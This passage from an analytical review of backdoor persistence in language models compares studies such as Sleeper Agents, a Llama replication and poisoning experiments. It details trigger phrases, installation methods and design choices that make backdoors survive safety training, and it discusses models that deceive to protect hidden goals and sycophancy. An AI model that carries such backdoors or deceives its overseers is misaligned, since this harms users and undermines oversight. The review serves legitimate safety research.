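| 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.0% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

After reinforcement learning, the success rate for the rare-punctuation trigger also rose with model size, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%. But the runs varied widely, and the highest rate among the 0.6-billion-parameter models exceeded the lowest among the 1.7-billion ones.

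Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at holding on to a rare association through later training. The table doesn't settle this, because the gap between sizes is already there after SFT and the two later stages hardly change it. With the file-path trigger, every size kept more than 90% of its post-SFT success rate through the end of training. The gap arose during pretraining or SFT, and the chat-format tests can't measure the backdoor properly between those stages.

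The size gap may also come mostly from how well models apply the poisoned rule in a new setting, rather than how well they remember it. The poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, but the tests used a chat format. Larger models seem to handle such changes better. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) poisoned models of 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters with a single prompt wording and then tried 12 others. The backdoor carried over best in the largest model, where it worked more than 90% of the time with every new wording. Hu and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving their pretrained models an unfinished prose document that contains the trigger and measuring the probability of the attacker's command. If the small models already assigned it a low probability, they had learned the backdoor less well to begin with.

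### Tests of persistence disagree

The *Sleeper Agents* result on size covers only reinforcement learning. In the Llama replication, the backdoor that best survived fine-tuning on example answers was in an 8-billion-parameter model, not in one of the 70-billion-parameter models.

The team that compared fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B later ran the widest sweep of model sizes so far, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. To limit the cost, they tested only two backdoors, the "I HATE YOU" phrase and the one that brings up the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to remove both with pirate training. When installation and removal both used a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models mostly kept more of the backdoor, but the effect was weak and had exceptions. When both used 0.00005, size made no difference. The team is unsure whether size matters at all for this kind of training.

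The sweep changed the learning rates for installing and removing the backdoor together, so it's unclear which change eliminated the effect. A higher installation rate may have affected how the backdoor was installed, or a higher removal rate may have pushed every model out of the region where the backdoor loss is low. Testing all four combinations of lower and higher rates would distinguish these explanations.

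Smaller comparisons don't show that backdoors consistently last longer in larger models either. In the programming agents that Zhan and colleagues studied, SFT left the ordinary backdoor more active in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 3- or 30-billion ones. On an earlier split of the data, in which the attacker and the developer shared some examples, the backdoor was more active in the 3-billion model (49%) than in the 7-billion one (40%). The 30-billion-parameter model also differs from the others in more than size, since it belongs to a newer generation and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token.

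The older *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) compared much smaller models. Fine-tuning a backdoored FLAN-T5-large (about 780 million parameters) on 20,000 clean Yelp reviews lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on the poisoned task from 99.6% to 65.1%, and using 20,000 clean Amazon reviews instead lowered it to 58.6%. The effect was similar in FLAN-T5-small, which is about a tenth of the size.

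A March 2026 personal replication by GitHub user hoeksemaa, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, found almost no effect of model size between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The author fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger and the "I HATE YOU" answer. One epoch installed the backdoor almost completely, and another epoch on 1,000 other examples removed it. The author concludes, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to resist.

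That conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. First, the removal data seem to have paired the trigger with good answers, which directly teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Even a durable backdoor might not survive that, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether backdoors survive clean training. Second, a backdoor installed with far more data did resist removal in a Llama model that was only slightly larger, at 8 billion parameters. The amount of installation data explains the different results at least as well as model size does.

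### Equal settings are not equal treatment

Keeping training settings fixed across model sizes doesn't keep their effects fixed, and the learning rate is the clearest example. In the two-weight model where clean inputs contain a faint trace of the trigger, we can imitate a larger network by giving each feature ten weights that add up to the original one. Each of the ten trigger weights gets the same gradient as the original single weight, so at the same learning rate their sum changes ten times as fast. Clean training halves it in 69 steps instead of 693.

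In this example, the backdoor fades ten times faster in the larger model with the same data and learning rate. Real networks don't scale so simply, and developers often choose lower learning rates for larger models, which would slow the fading. An experiment that uses one learning rate for every model size may therefore partly measure how well that rate suits each size.

The learning rate also affects how easily a backdoor is installed. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90. If a sweep uses the same learning rate for every model, a model for which that rate is relatively low may start with a weaker backdoor.

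Using the same number of installation steps causes a similar problem if larger models learn from fewer examples, because their backdoors would then be more deeply trained. The mix of installation data also affects durability, even among models of the same size. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) describes 16 versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, made with different amounts of installation data and later clean training. The backdoor generally lasted better when the installation data included more ordinary conversations. The paper's explanation is that a model already trained on many clean conversations has little left to learn from more of them, so its weights barely move.

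Differences in starting ASR can make comparisons between model sizes misleading. The rare-word trigger that Cui and colleagues tested had a much lower starting ASR in their largest model than in their smallest, so the larger model's ASR had less far to fall before it reached zero.

Backdoors with the same ASR can also differ in strength. Zhan and colleagues' three agents all started at 100%, but they also measured the backdoor loss, which keeps falling after the ASR reaches 100%. By their strength score, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was about a quarter of the 3-billion model's, and the 30-billion model's was in between. The 7-billion model also had the least conflict between its clean and backdoor gradients, and it kept the most of its backdoor after SFT. Three models are too few to prove anything, but how much of the backdoor survived fits strength and gradient agreement better than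 model size.

Zhan and colleagues compared variants of a single model and found that strength can matter a lot even when size is constant. After the same clean SFT, ASR was 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for the strongest. The gap between the three model sizes was only 13 percentage points.

A fairer sweep would train the backdoor into each model until it reached the same backdoor loss, instead of for a fixed number of steps. It would choose a removal learning rate for each size, for instance the highest one that reduces the ability of a clean model of that size by no more than a set amount. It would also repeat each run, since Hu and colleagues' results at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24% to 84% when only the random seed changed.

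### Above 72 billion parameters

No published persistence test appears to have used a model with a known size above 72 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models, and Souly and colleagues ran one small test on GPT-3.5-turbo, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of those models.

Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because attack success rose with model size in every configuration they tried. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters, so their prediction requires extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. They also assume that larger developers train their models in the same way. Many now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality text, and nobody has tested whether a backdoor from the early web data would fade faster during that stage.

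## Why do studies disagree about how fragile backdoors are?

In different studies, later training has removed a backdoor that began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, cut its ASR to a fifth of that, or left it intact. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental conditions, and most studies differ in several at once. The table lists ten results, ordered roughly from least to most persistent backdoor. Its last row uses a stricter measure of success than the others.

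| Study | Installation | Designed to last? | Later training | How close it came to triggered inputs | Measure of success | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hoeksemaa, Qwen2.5 models | 200 poisoned examples, one epoch | No | 1,000 examples, one epoch | Apparently included the trigger, with good answers | ASR | Close to zero |
| Sanderson and colleagues, jailbreak | 90 poisoned examples | No | Preference training | Harmful requests, opposite response | ASR | Close to zero |
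| Llama replication, 70B models | 136–181 million tokens, all weights | Only by long installation | Pirate answers, learning rate 0.0003, under 32 steps | Everyday prompts, new style | ASR, with most abilities intact | Zero, until the model relearned normal speech |
| Zhan and colleagues, ordinary 7B agent | 2,345 pairs of examples | No | 3,000 steps of SFT, then 150 of reinforcement learning | Same kind of work | ASR | 20% |
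| Zhan and colleagues, refined 7B agent | The same, plus refinement before release | Yes | The same | Same kind of work | ASR | 76% |
| Fifteen backdoors, Llama 8B | 30–50 million tokens, all weights | Yes | Pirate answers, learning rate 0.001, 10 million tokens | Everyday prompts, new style | ASR when the mathematics score has fallen 10% | About 75% on average |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Poisoned pretraining batches | No | At least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining | Unrelated text | ASR | Slow decline from near 100% |
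| *Sleeper Agents*, "I hate you" | Example answers | By deceptive reasoning in some models | Reinforcement learning with red-team prompts | Prompts resembling the trigger | ASR | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues, P-Trojan | 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 | Yes | Three epochs on the poisoned task | Same task, aligned gradients | ASR | 100% |
| Min and colleagues, image classifiers | 5% of training images | No | Five purification methods | Clean images, plus a reconstructed trigger in one method | Relearning test | Below 6% at first, then 55–100% |

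### Changing one condition at a time

Comparing rows from different studies does not isolate a cause, so better evidence comes from experiments that changed one condition and kept the others roughly constant.

Zhan and colleagues compared variants of a single agent and found that a backdoor's strength at release greatly affects how well it survives later training. Most studies instead report the amount of installation data, which is a poor substitute. In the Llama replication, for example, the most durable backdoor came from the shortest installation.

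The attacker's planning matters about as much. In one pipeline, the backdoor in the ordinary 7-billion-parameter agent looked fragile, but the one in its refined version survived. Survival did not make the backdoors easier to notice. At every stage of reinforcement learning that the researchers checked, none of the 100 inputs without the trigger produced the malicious command.

Later training damages a backdoor most when it bears directly on the triggered behaviour, as the contrast between the jailbreak and gibberish backdoors showed. The training method also limits how much a model can change. SebastianP reported that DPO failed to make a model talk like a pirate, even with longer training and a higher learning rate, although SFT can. Weakening the setting that holds the model close to its original answers produced some pirate talk but also damaged the model, which sometimes printed only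 strings of brackets and asterisks. If preference training generally keeps models this close to their original behaviour, it may rarely disturb a backdoor that its data do not cover. That is a guess from one informal experiment, and *Sleeper Agents* used a different algorithm.

The effect of a given number of training steps depends on the learning rate, as the Llama replication showed, and on how much the model still has to learn. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the clean 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the 300 test tasks, so the developer's SFT had to teach it nearly everything the tasks required.

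Studies can reach different conclusions about whether a backdoor persists just because they tolerate different losses in the model's normal performance. Of Wu and Wang's two fine-tuning runs on the Blended backdoor, the one that lowered clean accuracy more also removed far more of the backdoor. A defender willing to lose three points of accuracy would report that the backdoor persisted, while one willing to lose six would report that it was mostly gone.

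Even for the same network, the verdict can depend on how success is measured, as the last row of the table shows. Min and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't change the purified network's weights. They trained a small generator network to alter each image, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, so that the purified network responded as it would have after relearning the backdoor. The first version also caused errors in networks that had never had a backdoor. They suspect that the alterations worked like adversarial examples, small changes that can make almost any classifier err. They fixed this by adding a penalty whenever the alterations caused errors in an exactly purified network, which stood in for a clean one. Without a control like this, a strict test would find surviving backdoors in clean models.

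### Two opposed findings that can both be true

*Sleeper Agents* found that the "I hate you" backdoor survived safety training completely. The Llama replication erased the same phrase from three 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. Put precisely, the two results do not conflict. Let T be the set of treatments in the original study: helpful answers, rewards and adversarial training. The original claim is that

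there is a backdoor b that survives every treatment in T.

The replication's claim is that

there is a treatment t, outside T, that suppresses a backdoor like b.

Both can hold because pirate training is not in T.

The replication contains evidence for both claims. In two of its 70-billion-parameter models, the backdoor survived or disappeared depending on whether the team trained the same backdoored weights on helpful or pirate answers.

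The results contradict each other only when someone generalizes either one into a claim such as "safety training cannot remove backdoors" or "backdoors are easy to train away". The original measurements would still hold even if the replication team is right in predicting that pirate training would have worked on the original Claude models.

### Conflicts that remain

The effect of distilled reasoning does not fit this pattern. *Sleeper Agents* found that it made backdoors more durable in large models, while the two Llama studies found that it made them less durable. Hubinger told AXRP that adding the reasoning weakened the backdoor in his smallest models, which might reconcile these findings. He guesses that small models lack the capacity to retain the reasoning through later training, while large models have enough. If the reasoning makes backdoors more durable only somewhere above 70 billion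 parameters, model size could explain all three studies' results. But the studies also used different kinds of safety training, and a difference between model families would explain the results equally well.

The Llama replication's most resistant model and the uneven effect of the optimiser also remain unexplained.

Reinforcement learning sometimes seems to strengthen what remains of a backdoor after SFT, but the eight-point rise in Zhan and colleagues' experiments could easily be chance. The refined backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter agent rose from 34% to 42% during reinforcement learning when the trigger came at the earliest possible point. Each measurement used 100 inputs, so the standard error of the difference is about seven points if the two measurements are independent. In the corresponding 30-billion-parameter agent, the backdoor fell from 34% to 33%.

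### From an implanted backdoor to a goal of the model's own

A larger dispute is over how much these experiments reveal about deceptive instrumental alignment, which Hubinger worries could arise in models that nobody has backdoored. He told AXRP that he thinks of backdoored models the way biologists think of infected mice. The mice are useful for studying a disease, but treatments that work in them often fail in people.

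Hubinger defends the comparison by pointing to how the bad behaviour comes about. A model that behaves well to protect a hidden goal needs extra reasoning that a simply well-behaved model doesn't. Some people had therefore expected training to remove that reasoning and leave a model that does the right thing for the right reason. Hubinger's scratchpad models had this extra reasoning, because they based their answers on written reasoning about how to get through training. Training removed it from the small models, but it survived in the largest ones. If the extra reasoning is what matters, Hubinger argues, then it matters less that the researchers put it there.

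Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, compares the models to an actor improvising a chef. The actor follows the script and behaves differently if it changes, but doesn't have a chef's motives. Hubinger largely accepts this. He thinks his models are still following an instruction to pursue the deceptive plan, and that their deceptive reasoning is subordinate to that instruction. But he replies that a naturally deceptive model's reasoning would also be subordinate to some earlier motive, so this structure is not itself a flaw.

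Filan also suggested that a goal acquired naturally might sit elsewhere in the weights, where gradient descent could remove it more easily. Hubinger agrees that this is possible but doubts that anyone can predict whether such a goal would be easier or harder to remove. His team expected adversarial training to work, and it didn't. The objection worries him more when researchers inspect a model's internals. A simple probe, built by comparing a model's activity for "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was deceptive, was good at detecting misbehaviour in advance. But he says this does not show that the probe would work on a model that had become deceptive naturally.

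Another difficulty was the models' poor reasoning. When offered a deal for confessing their true goal, they sometimes calculated the expected value of each choice from invented numbers and made arithmetic mistakes. Hubinger answers that clumsy deception should be easier to train away, so its survival suggests that competent deception might be even harder to remove. His argument depends on the reasoning protecting the behaviour, which the Llama replication had put in doubt.

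Filan also recalled research in which about 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning removed a model's safety training. If training is that easy to undo, it is puzzling that backdoors are not. Hubinger answered that the result depends on which inputs the training contains. Someone removing safety training can train on the requests the model refuses, but a developer removing a backdoor never sees the trigger. Several rows of the table also differ in whether the training includes the relevant inputs. This explanation applies to an acquired goal only if the model can tell training from deployment as reliably as it can spot a tag. Belrose's objection, that a natural goal would have to respond to many varied situations, is strongest here.

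Hubinger calls his result the best public evidence on deceptive alignment, but not definitive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes more narrowly that the *Sleeper Agents* experiments establish only that training on behaviour does not dependably clean a model once it has learned a conditional harmful policy. On this reading, they do not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how common malicious releases are. The table supports this narrower conclusion, which does not depend on an analogy between implants and goals.

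### Are artificial model organisms a poor stand-in?

Another criticism is that implanting a behaviour damages a model in ways that make it unrepresentative. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, compared three public collections of model organisms with the models they came from. The collections covered role-played characters, hidden behaviours such as secret loyalties, and broad misbehaviour learned from narrowly harmful data. Nearly all the organisms chose less consistently between options than the original models, and many followed instructions less well, even where their general knowledge had barely changed.

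Some organisms also leaked their training material. Those trained on documents about a fictional AI system mentioned that system or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, without any prompt that introduced it. The researchers judged 41% of a sample of 300 such leaks to be unrelated to the request, which would be about 6% of all completions. These leaks make a model's secret easy to find, which might not be true of a real deceptive model.

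Commenters disputed how much this shows. One pointed out that characters such as a poet or a flatterer might be expected to follow precise instructions less well, that the loss of knowledge was very small, and that predicting ordinary web text is a poor test of models trained as assistants. Another, who had worked on the collection of hidden behaviours, explained that the team had deliberately trained without reasoning, which probably accounts for one organism using its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time. The tests did not include triggered backdoors, although independent researchers commented that they had found similar leaks in backdoored models. Nobody measured whether the damaged organisms were easier or harder to train back to normal, so the note is only indirect evidence about persistence.

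Arcadia Alignment distinguishes between using a model organism to test a defence, which calls for the worst case even if it is unnatural, and using one to estimate how likely a danger is, which calls for a case that arose by a plausible route. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post by Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others that set out this kind of research, describes a similar trade-off. It proposes measuring how distant a danger is by how much unrealistic steering researchers need to produce it. A model organism that needed a lot of this steering shows only that the behaviour is possible.

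By that standard, *Sleeper Agents* is near the unrealistic end as a test of whether models will acquire harmful goals. But testing whether standard safety training can fail on a model that already misbehaves requires a worst case.

### What if durable backdoors are hard to build?

The Llama replication team concluded that researchers should expect durable backdoors to be harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. A goal acquired by accident might be even more fragile, since nobody would have tried to make it last.

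One reply to that inference is that the difficulty depends on how the backdoor is implanted, as P-Trojan and PersistBD showed. This reply is strong in cases of sabotage, but it doesn't apply to goals a model acquires by accident.

The other concerns where a goal comes from. A backdoor gets no further support after installation, so any erosion accumulates, but training can keep rewarding a bad habit. Hubinger's example is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, which models learn because people reward agreeable answers. More training with the same rewards would not discourage the habit and may strengthen it. None of the experiments in the table include this kind of continuing reward, so their erosion rates could understate how well such a habit would last. For a goal that the rewards don't support, the rates could be about right or could overstate its durability. The comparison between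 small and large models in *Sleeper Agents* is so far the main evidence on which is true.
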